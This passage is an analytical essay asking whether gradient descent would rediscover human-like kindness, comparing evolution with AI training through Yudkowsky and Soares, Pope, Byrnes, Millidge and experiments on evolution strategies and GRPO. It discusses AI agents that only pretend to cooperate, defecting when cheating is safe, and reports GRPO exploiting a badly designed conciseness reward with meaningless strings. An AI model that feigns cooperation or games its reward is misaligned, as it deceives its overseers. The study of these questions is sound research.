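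The dependence on circumstances can also work in AI's favor. *The selfish machine* describes natural selection as a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, with altruism evolving only under certain conditions, and it warns against projecting these traits onto AI. Gradient descent might miss human spite and the urge to dominate as well as human kindness. An AI that differs from humans is therefore not necessarily worse, though this wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry mainly about an AI that destroys people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

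### Honest before clever

Our ancestors had to seem honest in many situations before they were clever enough to tell when lying was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is part of why some people genuinely care about honesty. If the cleverness had come first, evolution might have produced people who were honest only when it paid. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument about kindness, and describes hypothetical aliens who became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. They might ally only with those whose kinship they could calculate or who had an explicit agreement with them.

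The example of the stranger you may or may not meet again shows how this could work. An ancestor whose judgement was right nine times in ten did better by helping everyone, which earned 5 points on average, than by checking first. A descendant who is right 99 times in 100 would earn 5.34 points by checking first, but by then the habit of helping everyone is already established.

The order matters only if something keeps the habit in place once it is no longer the best policy. In humans, the gain from dropping it may be small, other people may avoid those who lack it, and genetic change takes many generations. Gradient descent can change a network much faster, but if the training tasks never include a safe chance to cheat, honest behavior never loses any reward, and the habit may survive however clever the system becomes. If the tasks include many such chances and reward the systems that take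 them, training can remove the habit. Soares warns that an AI might find better ways to reach its goals before it comes to value cooperation for its own sake, and would then have no reason to keep cooperating.

Whether AI systems learn to cooperate before they learn strategy depends on how developers train them. An agent that starts from random parameters has no cooperative habits. Defecting earns more reward against partners who also act at random, so the agent will probably learn to defect first. To learn that reciprocity increases its reward, it has to detect how a partner responds over several rounds. It may therefore learn to exploit others first and to cooperate later, if at all, which is the opposite of the order in humans.

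For a language model, the order is harder to define. In pretraining, it learns about both honesty and deception before anyone has rewarded it for either. Post-training then commonly rewards helpful and honest replies, and developers may later add long tasks that require planning. So the model may behave cooperatively before it can carry out a strategy well, even though it learned about deception in pretraining. Children also learn to say thank you before they learn to negotiate, but they haven't first read large amounts of text about deception.

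Yudkowsky and Soares add that gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, whereas the human genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. A network might therefore learn honesty in one kind of situation and dishonesty in another, without needing a general habit. If so, teaching it early on to cooperate would protect against dishonesty only in the kinds of situations it had practised.

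### Is evolution the right comparison?

AI training differs from human evolution in several undisputed ways. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly instead of working through genes. The network doesn't have slow neurons that need to conserve calories, and current systems learn from text and artificial tasks instead of from life in a band of hunter-gatherers. People disagree about what follows from these differences.

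Researchers could make the environments more alike by raising AI agents in simulated tribes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that even evolution would repeat its results, reply that biologists have probably missed at least one vital cause of human kindness. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could reproduce human kindness by recreating its known causes. But a simulated tribe could still produce cooperative shortcuts, since the simulation might happen to include the missing cause.

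Other critics think that evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution works on two levels. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die unless they have passed it on through culture. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. By his estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, at two a second, while evolution takes a single step. AI developers normally run one long learning process instead and keep the result.

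Pope argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but his objection also applies to kindness. He and other supporters of shard theory, which holds that values grow out of what a learner is rewarded for, compare training with how a brain learns within a lifetime. On this view, the relevant precedent is a child who becomes kind through years of rewards and experience. Most children do become reasonably kind, so this precedent is more encouraging than evolution's record with lions. However, Pope says in a footnote that learning within a lifetime is not all that informative, only more informative than evolution.

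The sceptics can reply that a child doesn't start from random parameters. Evolution has already supplied a brain that finds some things rewarding, such as a parent's smile, and others painful, such as exclusion by friends. A kitten raised in the same household doesn't learn to keep promises. In response to the suggestion that we could raise an AI like a child, *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that human culture shapes people as it does because of their particular brains, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same upbringing.

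Byrnes accepts much of this. He thinks that a blind search in an environment where cooperation is rewarded is a bad way to look for kind AI. Humans have innate drives that lead most of them to develop social feelings, and he thinks researchers could instead find out how those drives work and adapt them for AI without copying every detail. In his exchange with Sotala, he doubted that companies would discover this while building more capable systems, because he thinks it would do little to improve capabilities. Success would show that people can design a kind AI, but not that gradient descent would discover kindness unaided, because the designers would have supplied the drives.

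A contributor to the online discussion *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* sets up the comparison differently, matching evolution with the whole field of AI research and learning within a lifetime with the training of one system. The contributor argues that a gap remains on both levels. People don't simply value whatever their brains reward, and they don't simply value having descendants. An AI's values might likewise differ both from what its training rewarded and from what its designers intended. Another contributor expects the gap between the AI's values and its designers' intentions to be much smaller than the one evolution left, though it may not disappear.

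Pope also thinks data matters more than the choice of optimizer. He expects replacing Adam, a common version of gradient descent, with a newer one called Lion would barely affect how nice a language model was. This seems plausible, but both are forms of gradient descent, so comparing them wouldn't show what happens when gradient descent replaces natural selection. His point is more relevant to inheritance, because if a model's values come mostly from its data, the fact that humans wrote the data may matter more than how training differs from evolution.

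Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested selective breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behavior, although breeding might fail at abilities far beyond ours. Dogs are an encouraging example, since people bred them from wolves and most get on well with humans.

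A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to this in a personal capacity, using tigers as an example. Tigers' bright orange fur is good camouflage because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to humans. Developers might similarly produce an AI that behaves well on everything they measure and badly elsewhere. He also pointed out that dog breeders started with an animal whose basic traits they already knew. Wolves lived in packs and cared for their young before anyone tried to tame them, whereas a new network has no social instincts.

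A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies selects for friendliness itself. That may be a sensible way to build a cooperative AI, but, like a bonus for sharing, it can't show whether training would rediscover kindness on its own. The breeder also sees only behavior, and Ana, Ben and Carla would all return a wallet in front of the person who scored them.

### How unlikely is kindness?

Even if every comparison with humans fails, it doesn't follow that AI systems have almost no chance of being kind. Christiano made this objection in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. As he understands Yudkowsky's view, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and AI systems almost none, because human kindness depended on so many particular circumstances. Christiano counts about ten, including the need to trade favors, the inability to keep explicit track of them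 and the habit of living close to allies. He replies that such a list is only a reason not to infer too much from the human case. To conclude that the chance is almost zero, Yudkowsky has to assume that kindness is so strange that other processes hardly ever produce it.

Soares tried to restate Christiano's position in numbers. In his version, the one kind of intelligent mind we have seen cares at least a little about others, so we might give the next kind a 50% chance of doing the same. Learning how much that caring depended on human circumstances might lower the chance to 10%, but it shouldn't lower it to 0.1%.

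Whether a long list of circumstances behind human kindness should make us doubt that an AI would become kind depends on how those circumstances combine. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 50% chance of occurring in an AI's training. If kindness requires all ten, its chance is about 1 in 1,000, but if any one is enough, its chance is about 99.9%. We can therefore infer very little from the length of the list alone.

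The evolutionary models support the more hopeful calculation for habits like Ben's, because any of several conditions can favor such habits once there are some cooperators to meet. Concern like Carla's seems to need more, because her partners may have to be able to tell why she helps, or her mind may have to connect other people's suffering to her own. The sceptical argument is therefore more convincing about terminal concern than about cooperative habits.

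*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. An analogy may be enough for the weak conclusion, because a few plausible alternatives show that kindness isn't inevitable. The strong conclusion is about how often gradient descent would find kindness, and facts about lions or hunter-gatherers can't establish that frequency. The frequency depends partly on which solutions gradient descent favors when several would work equally well, which researchers can study directly.

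## How differently do the two processes search?

Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that work, while gradient descent computes which direction lowers the error and moves that way. In the simplest case, both follow the same path on average, so the randomness of evolution's changes is not enough reason to expect them to find different designs.

### Two update rules

Gradient descent replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), so it needs the slope of the error, ∇L. A mutate-and-select rule adds a small random number to every parameter and needs only the resulting change in the error, ΔL. It keeps the mutated network with probability min(1, e^(−βΔL)), so it always keeps a mutation that lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, though less often when β is larger.

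Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that for very small mutations this rule amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. If the mutations have a standard deviation of σ, the parameters change by an average of −(βσ²/2)∇L at each step, which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

The one-parameter network that has to turn 2 into 6 shows why. Its parameter is 1, its squared error is 16 and the slope of the error is −16. Suppose each mutation raises or lowers the parameter by 0.01 with equal probability, and β is 1. Raising it lowers the error by about 0.16, so that mutation always survives. Lowering it increases the error by about as much, and that mutation survives 85% of the time. The average change is half of 0.01 minus half of 0.0085, or roughly 0.0007 upward. The formula gives 0.0008, and the match improves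 as the mutations shrink. On a steeper slope, more of the harmful mutations would fail, so the parameter would drift faster.

The strictest version of the rule rejects every mutation that raises the error. The drift still points downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is, as in clipped gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 mutate-and-select runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. So did the average of 100 runs in a deeper network with 7,489 parameters. The agreement broke down when the mutations were too large.

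The proof assumes a single network with a fixed architecture and an error that depends only on that network's parameters. The researchers point out that more complicated schemes, which mutate interacting populations or change how a network's units are connected, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection does both. A social animal also has no fixed error to lower, because a cooperator that does well among cooperators may do badly among defectors.

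The average of many runs can also differ from the individual runs. When Whitelam and colleagues used a rule that kept some harmful mutations, the average resembled gradient descent, but single runs looked little like it. If half the runs in an experiment produced agents that cooperate and half produced agents that defect, an agent with the average of their parameters might do neither.

The proof shows that searching blindly is not enough to make evolution find different designs from gradient descent. If evolution does find different designs, something else about it must be responsible.

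### Genes, synapses and parameters

Natural selection changes how common different genes are. Genes guide the growth of a brain, and experience then alters that brain, so selection affects the connections between neurons only indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the amount of information each process can transmit as the most important known difference between them.

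The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters. Recording a letter takes two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, expect the true figure to be far lower, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome with the brain in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, and identifying the neuron a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits.

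| | Parts | Space needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion bases | 750 megabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a language model | 405 billion parameters | about 810 gigabytes, at 16 bits each |
| Human brain | at least 100 trillion synapses | about 460 terabytes |

A full list of the brain's wiring would be about 600,000 times too big for the genome. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes therefore have to encode general rules, such as which types of cell connect to which, and those rules produce the details. The language model's parameters take up about 1,000 times as much space as the genome, and training can set each of them separately.

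This makes it plausible that human social instincts are fairly simple, but it is weaker evidence about human social behavior as a whole. The bottleneck limits the drives and starting points that people are born with, while what they learn during their lives doesn't have to pass through the genome. A child, for example, learns thousands of details about whom to trust and which lies adults will believe.

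Selection can also change the body plan. Mutations can enlarge a brain region or make a hormone act on a new circuit, but gradient descent can't add a layer to a model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that each involves about four operations that must happen in sequence, which limits the model to about 500 successive steps before it produces the next word or piece of a word. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that evolution can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change the body plan.

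A fixed architecture probably doesn't rule out cooperative shortcuts, since a habit like Ben's shouldn't need 500 steps. Models can also do longer calculations by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. Developers also change architectures from one model to the next, though mostly to make models more capable or cheaper to run.

### How much can a generation learn?

The genome's size limits how much information selection can store, and there is a separate limit on how fast selection can store it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the rate for our ancestors at a handful of bits per generation.

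Suppose one person in 1,024 carries a gene variant, and selection spreads it to everyone. Singling out one possibility in 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, so the gene pool has gained ten bits. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant doesn't depend on how strong selection is. Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number corresponds to the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts. On this account, if selection eliminates half of every generation, the population gains about one bit per generation, and the ten bits take ten generations.

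Hledík and colleagues proved a much looser limit. A population can gain at most kNC bits of information per generation, where N is the population's size, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents. With k = 2, a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that could fill a tenth of the genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong, which uses more variation in fitness per bit, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

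The limit grows with the population because each generation has thousands of parents, and selection can slightly influence who they are. Selection works most efficiently when it acts weakly on many places in the genome. In one of the team's simulations, 1,000 places together held 88 bits about a trait, although each held less than a tenth of a bit. This is a problem for the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution had to encode each feature of the brain in a handful of genes. A trusting temperament might instead depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

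A step of gradient descent can change all 405 billion of Llama's parameters, but the model can't learn more from that step than the feedback contains. In pretraining, every word of text provides some feedback, so a batch of a million words might supply a million bits or more. An agent learning from rewards gets much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent already knows its own move, so it learns from its payoff only whether its partner cooperated, which is at most one bit. A training step based on 1,000 rounds therefore provides at most 1,000 bits, not far above the limit of 600 bits for a generation of evolution.

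An agent trained without human data can still take many thousands of steps in the time a human generation lasts. But gradient descent's large per-step advantage over evolution comes mostly from text. That advantage matters most for whether models inherit cooperative shortcuts from human writing, and much less for whether agents without human data would rediscover them.

### Are simple designs more likely?

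Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude from the bottleneck, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that natural selection favors simple solutions "much more sharply" than gradient descent does. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, and genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look friendly.

Evolution seems to have a simplicity bias: it finds designs with short descriptions more often than complicated ones that work equally well. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey is extremely unlikely to type "01" 500 times in a row. But if its typewriter runs whatever it types as a computer program, it only has to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times. Genes are like a program for building a body. Random mutations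 are more likely to hit on a short program than a long one, so bodies that need only a short program appear more often.

The researchers tested this with simulated genomes that described square tiles that stick together into shapes. All 16-tile shapes were equally fit, and more than 13 million were possible. The 17 most symmetrical shapes were about a millionth of the total, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. They found similar patterns in real protein complexes and RNA molecules.

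Simple shapes won in the simulation because mutation produced them more often. Selection didn't favor any 16-tile shape over another. The researchers' formula caps the probability of a design at 2^(−aK−b), where K is the length of its description and a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description divide the cap by about 1,000.

It is less clear that this applies to friendship. Johnston and colleagues warn that the bias may be weak for complex traits that many genes affect, and temperament is probably such a trait. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, simple computer-drawn creatures he used to illustrate evolution. It adds that clear evidence about how real bodies develop will be harder to find than evidence about molecules.

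Neural networks have a simplicity bias too. If you choose a network's parameters at random, it is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with this kind of random sampling. Among functions that fit the training data, gradient descent tended to find the ones that random parameters produce most often. Johnston and colleagues cite this work as support for their account of evolution. In both cases, what the search finds depends heavily on how genes or parameters translate into behavior, and less on the search method.

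These findings show a bias in both processes, but they don't show that it is much stronger in evolution. The two processes are hard to compare because they encode designs differently. A genome can make a body symmetrical by using one set of instructions for both sides, while an ordinary network may have to learn each side separately. A design that is simple for genes can therefore be complicated for a network, and vice versa.

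The genomic bottleneck is the best support for the claim. Shuvaev and colleagues imitated it in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) by having a small network generate the connections of a much larger one. They compressed several networks by orders of magnitude this way. Even before any training of its own, the large network often performed almost as well as a fully trained one. On complex tasks, networks that had passed through the bottleneck also adapted better to new problems. These results suggest that a tight limit on information favors simple, general circuits.

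But gradient descent can face a bottleneck too. An engineer can use it to train a small network that builds a large one. Ordinary language models also have to compress what they learn. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text, over 70 times the size of the model's parameters. The model can store far more than a genome, but it can't memorize a separate response to everything in its training data.

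### Is a real friend simpler than a pretender?

Even if evolution strongly favors simple designs, that explains kindness only if real concern is simpler than pretended concern. Which is simpler depends on what else the mind can already do.

Suppose genes need 1,000 bits to make an animal care about its friends, and 50 bits for each rule about when cheating is safe. An animal that only pretends to care, and can't plan, needs a separate rule for each kind of situation. If it meets ten kinds, the rules take only 500 bits and pretending is simpler than caring, but if it meets 100 kinds, they take 5,000 bits and caring is simpler.

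If the animal can plan, perhaps because planning helped its ancestors hunt, it can work out for itself when cheating is safe, so a pretender needs hardly any extra instructions. Caring still takes 1,000 bits, because being able to plan doesn't make an animal value anyone else's welfare. These numbers are invented, but they show that the simplicity argument works best for minds that face many social situations and plan badly. Our ancestors may well have been like this at some stage, which fits the claim that humans had to seem honest before they were clever. Ana is different because she already has everything she needs to pretend.

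Concern may also be hard to encode. The genome has to build the brain before that brain has learned who its friends are, so genes can't specify those friends directly. Instead, cues such as a familiar face or a cry of pain have to trigger the right feeling. Nobody knows how long such instructions would be. The evidence for simplicity bias comes from molecules, tile shapes and artificial networks with well-defined outputs, where researchers can measure complexity, but there is no comparable measure for motives.

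Simplicity also matters only between designs that score about equally well. If training often rewards an agent for cheating when it is safe, an agent that pretends to cooperate will score higher than one that really does. And if the simplest design always won, kindness would have no advantage over selfishness, because "always defect" is as short a rule as "always cooperate".

### The same task for both optimizers

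Researchers have recently trained language models on the same tasks with both a gradient method and a form of artificial evolution. The gradient method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model writes several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

Evolution strategies work without gradients. The program makes perhaps 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores them all. It then replaces the model's parameters θ with θ + (α/N)ΣZᵢεᵢ, where N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Zᵢ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and α sets the step size. This moves the model towards noise that raised the score and away from noise that lowered it.

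*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models tested, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO. The smallest model solved 0.1% of the puzzles before training, 14.4% after training with evolution strategies, and at most 0.5% after training with GRPO.

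*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a smaller gap with a newer model trained on four tasks. On Countdown, the model reached 78.6% with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO, and the differences in mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension were about five points at most. But the two methods changed the model's parameters very differently. When the researchers trained the model on the tasks in sequence, evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

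Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most combinations of parameter changes barely affect the task, so noise accumulates in them without being corrected. If the model has d parameters and takes T steps, the squared distance should be about α²Td/N. For the first task, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was about 4 billion and N was 30. The formula predicts a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. Almost all the movement was therefore irrelevant to the task. Models partway between the two solutions also performed well, so there was no region of failure between them.

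The extra movement had side effects. After training on all four tasks, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Two optimizers can therefore reach about the same performance on the trained task while changing other behavior in different ways. Similarly, two agents that cooperate equally well in training might treat strangers differently outside it.

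The methods also differed in how readily they exploited a badly designed reward. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to be concise by rewarding answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were right. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies avoid it because they reward many slightly altered models together, so a trick that works only with very precise parameters gets little reward.

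If that explanation is right, evolution strategies might also select against a pretender, but only if slight changes to its parameters disrupt the pretending. Always defecting is especially robust to such changes because it takes no skill. The conciseness experiment was also small, with four runs for each setting.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made the first answer to a mathematics problem more accurate but narrowed the range of answers. With enough attempts, some original models solved more problems than their versions trained with reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies also improved the first answer but kept a wider range, and they usually overtook reinforcement learning when the models had more than two attempts. A gradient method might therefore eliminate an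 occasional cooperative response before it could become useful. However, the study tested only mathematics, and its team works at Cognizant, which produced much of the earlier Countdown research.

All these experiments began with models that had already learned from human text. They show that the choice of optimizer can affect what a model keeps and loses, but they can't show what either method would find starting from random parameters.

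### The same picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues looked inside networks that produce the same output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a small network that computed the color of each point from its position. Visitors chose pictures they liked from a set of random variants, and the program mutated the networks that made them, sometimes adding units or connections. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

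The researchers then trained a network with an equivalent architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent and starting from random parameters. The two pictures looked almost identical, but the networks were organized very differently. In the bred network, changing a single parameter could open or close the skull's mouth without changing the rest. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to meaningful features. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, because the network splits up related features and mixes unrelated ones.

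A social habit could be fractured in the same way. An agent with separate patterns for different situations might return every lost wallet but keep a double refund because none of its patterns covered that case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a similar guess that language models from 2024 are huge collections of relatively shallow patterns with a lot of overlap.

But the two processes differed in more than the optimizer. Gradient descent had to match a finished picture, while Picbreeder's visitors had no target and kept whatever interested them. The bred network also grew gradually from a simpler one. When Woolley and Stanley (2011) set an evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, it had great difficulty. This suggests that the lack of a fixed target may matter more than the lack of gradients. Kumar and colleagues also studied a few small networks that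 each drew one picture, and they present fracture in large models as a hypothesis.

### Artificial evolution is not natural selection

Evolution strategies leave out most of what happens in natural evolution. The 30 copies have no offspring. Instead, the program combines their noise into one new model and discards them. No brain has to grow from a genome, so there is no genomic bottleneck. The engineer also decides what counts as a good score.

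Picbreeder is closer to natural evolution in some ways, because its networks have descendants, separate lines can develop in different directions, and mutations can change the architecture. But visitors to the website choose which pictures reproduce, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to mate. They may prefer symmetrical or recognizable images, and that preference could help explain why the networks behind the pictures are so orderly.

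The biggest omission for cooperation is that the competitors never interact. The number of Countdown puzzles one copy of a language model solves doesn't depend on how another copy behaves, and a picture of a skull has no dealings with a picture of a butterfly. In a social species, an animal's number of offspring depends on whom it meets and how they treat it. Both evolution strategies and gradient descent can train agents that affect one another in this way, but an engineer has to build the interactions into the environment first.

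## Would an AI come to feel for others by using its model of itself?

Agents that affect one another do better if they can predict one another. An agent can do this with little extra computation by modelling others with the same internal machinery it uses for itself, which is called self-other reuse. Some writers think human sympathy began as a side effect of this reuse. If they are right, an AI system that predicted others in the same way might come to care about them too.

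### Wincing at someone else's toe

If Anyone Builds It offers a guess about why people often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Our ancestors needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them, but brains are hard to predict. Their one advantage was that their own brains worked in much the same way. So they evolved a mode of thinking in which they took on another person's knowledge and preferences and used their own brain to predict what that person would do. This mode wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

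Psychologists have a similar idea called simulation theory, which *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces to Robert Gordon in 1986. On this theory, people can predict what someone will do by imagining themselves in the other person's place, without a separate theory of how minds work. Its supporters often cite mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

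There is good evidence that the brain's response to other people's pain overlaps with its response to one's own. Beren Millidge (2023) notes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that watching someone in pain tends to activate the network of regions that responds to one's own pain. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, cite studies that found more overlap in people who had performed extreme acts of altruism and less in people with psychopathic traits.

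It is less clear that the overlap makes people care. People who already care about others may pay more attention to other people's pain, which could increase the overlap. Millidge points out that psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions and take pathological risks, so their weak response to other people's pain may be part of a broader problem. A brain region also contains so many neurons that two experiences can activate the same region through different cells.

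People can also simulate someone accurately without sharing the feeling. One person discussing Steven Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) describes turning a strategy game around at the last minute, imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. Millidge himself reports that neuroscientists distinguish three processes with separate circuits: working out what others think, feeling something like their pain, and wanting to help them. The three usually occur together in everyday life, so people can easily assume that the first causes the other two.

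### Starting without a human brain

If Anyone Builds It argues that gradient descent can't use this shortcut in the same way. It was easy for natural selection because self and other had the same kind of brain. An AI has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. Nor can it predict what people will find funny by checking what it finds funny. It has to learn from scratch how to model something unlike itself.

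This is convincing for a network with random parameters that has to predict humans. But agents that learn in a simulated tribe mostly meet agents like themselves, and sometimes exact copies, so each agent's own network could be a good model of its neighbors. Carauleanu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Self-Other Modeling, in which an agent predicts what another will do by using its own policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. The method assumes that the agents have similar rewards, and its designers built in this reuse of the policy.

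A language model learns to model people before anyone trains it to play an assistant, so it could build its model of the assistant out of its models of people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that evolution similarly repurposed the machinery our ancestors used to imagine others, so that they could imagine themselves. However, a language model would be reusing knowledge of how people act when they are hurt, and it might have no pain of its own for that knowledge to trigger.

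### The case for empathy by default

Millidge's argument doesn't require a human brain. He notes that an animal's innate rewards are few and simple, such as food and the absence of pain, while the situations it can meet are endlessly varied. The animal can't try them all, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates how much reward a situation will bring.

The reward model evaluates the brain's internal description of the situation. An efficient description uses the same concept of being hurt for everyone, because separate concepts for oneself and others could take twice as much storage and experience. "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" therefore have similar descriptions. A reward model that treats similar descriptions similarly will rate both as bad, even though the animal has felt pain only in the first case. Millidge calls this a kind of proto-empathy, which evolution could later strengthen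 towards friends and suppress towards rivals.

The theory predicts that empathy is common among mammals and strongest towards those who resemble us. Millidge cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. He also notes that people feel more empathy for their own group and for closely related species. But kin selection and reciprocity also predict concern for relatives and allies, so this evidence doesn't show that empathy began as a mistake in generalization.

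Sotala argues that caring about others takes only a small addition to simulating them, which social animals must do constantly. Even carrying a table with someone requires guessing which end they will take. But Byrnes's con man also simulates other people's wishes, and Millidge accepts that a perfect planner with a selfish goal could simulate your mind in detail and feel nothing when it hurt you. Sotala's account leaves open where the motive to help comes from, and Millidge attributes it to the reward model's mistake.

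### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replies that learning corrects this kind of mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who likes one can easily dislike the other. My eating tofu and my friend Ahmed's eating tofu differ in a more important way, because only the first fills me up. A brain that predicts the world well has to represent that difference, and its reward model can then learn to use it.

A very small value function, which estimates the reward a situation will bring, shows both the mistake and the correction. Suppose it has one weight for eating, whoever does it, and one weight for each person. The predicted reward for "I eat" is the eating weight plus the "I" weight, and for "you eat" it is the eating weight plus the "you" weight. All three weights start at 0. The learner gets a reward of 1 from its own meals and nothing from yours. After each meal, gradient descent takes the actual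 reward minus the predicted reward and adds a tenth of that difference to each of the two weights used in the prediction.

At first the learner notices only its own meals. The eating and "I" weights rise together until each is 0.5. The "you" weight is still 0, so your meals are worth 0.5 to the learner, although they have never fed it. The first time it watches you eat, it predicts 0.5 and gets nothing, so the eating and "you" weights each fall by 0.05 and the value of your meals drops to 0.4. The table shows what happens if you and the learner keep taking turns eating.

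| | Eating | "I" | "You" | Value of "I eat" | Value of "you eat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After only its own meals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After ten more meals each | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.25 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| In the end | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The eating weight never returns to 0. The learner still uses it for both situations, but the "you" weight now cancels it, so the learner assigns no value to your meals. The two situations still share part of their representation but no longer share a motive. Byrnes likewise expects the overlap in meaning to last, because thinking about anyone eating tofu involves the idea of tofu, but he expects the overlap in motivation to disappear quickly. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the baby's reward model soon learns that other people's hugs bring the baby no reward.

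### What could keep the two joined?

Adults feel for others, so if Byrnes is right, something must keep this correction from removing their sympathy. When he raised the problem in the comments on Millidge's essay, he suggested that the brain can detect when it is simulating someone else and doesn't send an error signal in those cases. In the example, the learner would never adjust its weights after watching you eat, and your meals would stay at 0.5. Byrnes said he didn't know how the brain would detect this.

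Millidge agreed with much of the objection. He said people lose some empathy through repeated exposure, and that strong optimization would probably remove the effect. He suggested other circuits in the brain use the initial response as a signal, and add reward or punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Both writers therefore rely on extra mechanisms to explain lasting human sympathy. Evolution could have supplied these through the genes, but an AI would have to acquire them in training or get them from its designers.

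Ordinary training can also preserve some of the overlap in weaker ways. Engineers often penalize large weights, which favors solutions that share weights. If the penalty in the example is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the learner still values your meals at about 0.03, compared with 0.94 for its own. Spillover can also survive in situations the learner hasn't met. If it has fallen into a pit but has never seen anyone else fall, it may rate your fall as bad until experience corrects it.

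The learner may also really benefit from other people's well-being. If you share your food with it, so that each of your meals brings it a reward of 0.3, the value it assigns to your meals will settle at 0.3. One contributor to the discussion of Byrnes's essay argues that a very social environment could produce empathy this way, without special circuits. Byrnes answers that people readily drop habits that no longer make sense. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't keep avoiding it once he was old enough. Concern that lasts only while it is rewarded would make the learner more like Ana than Carla.

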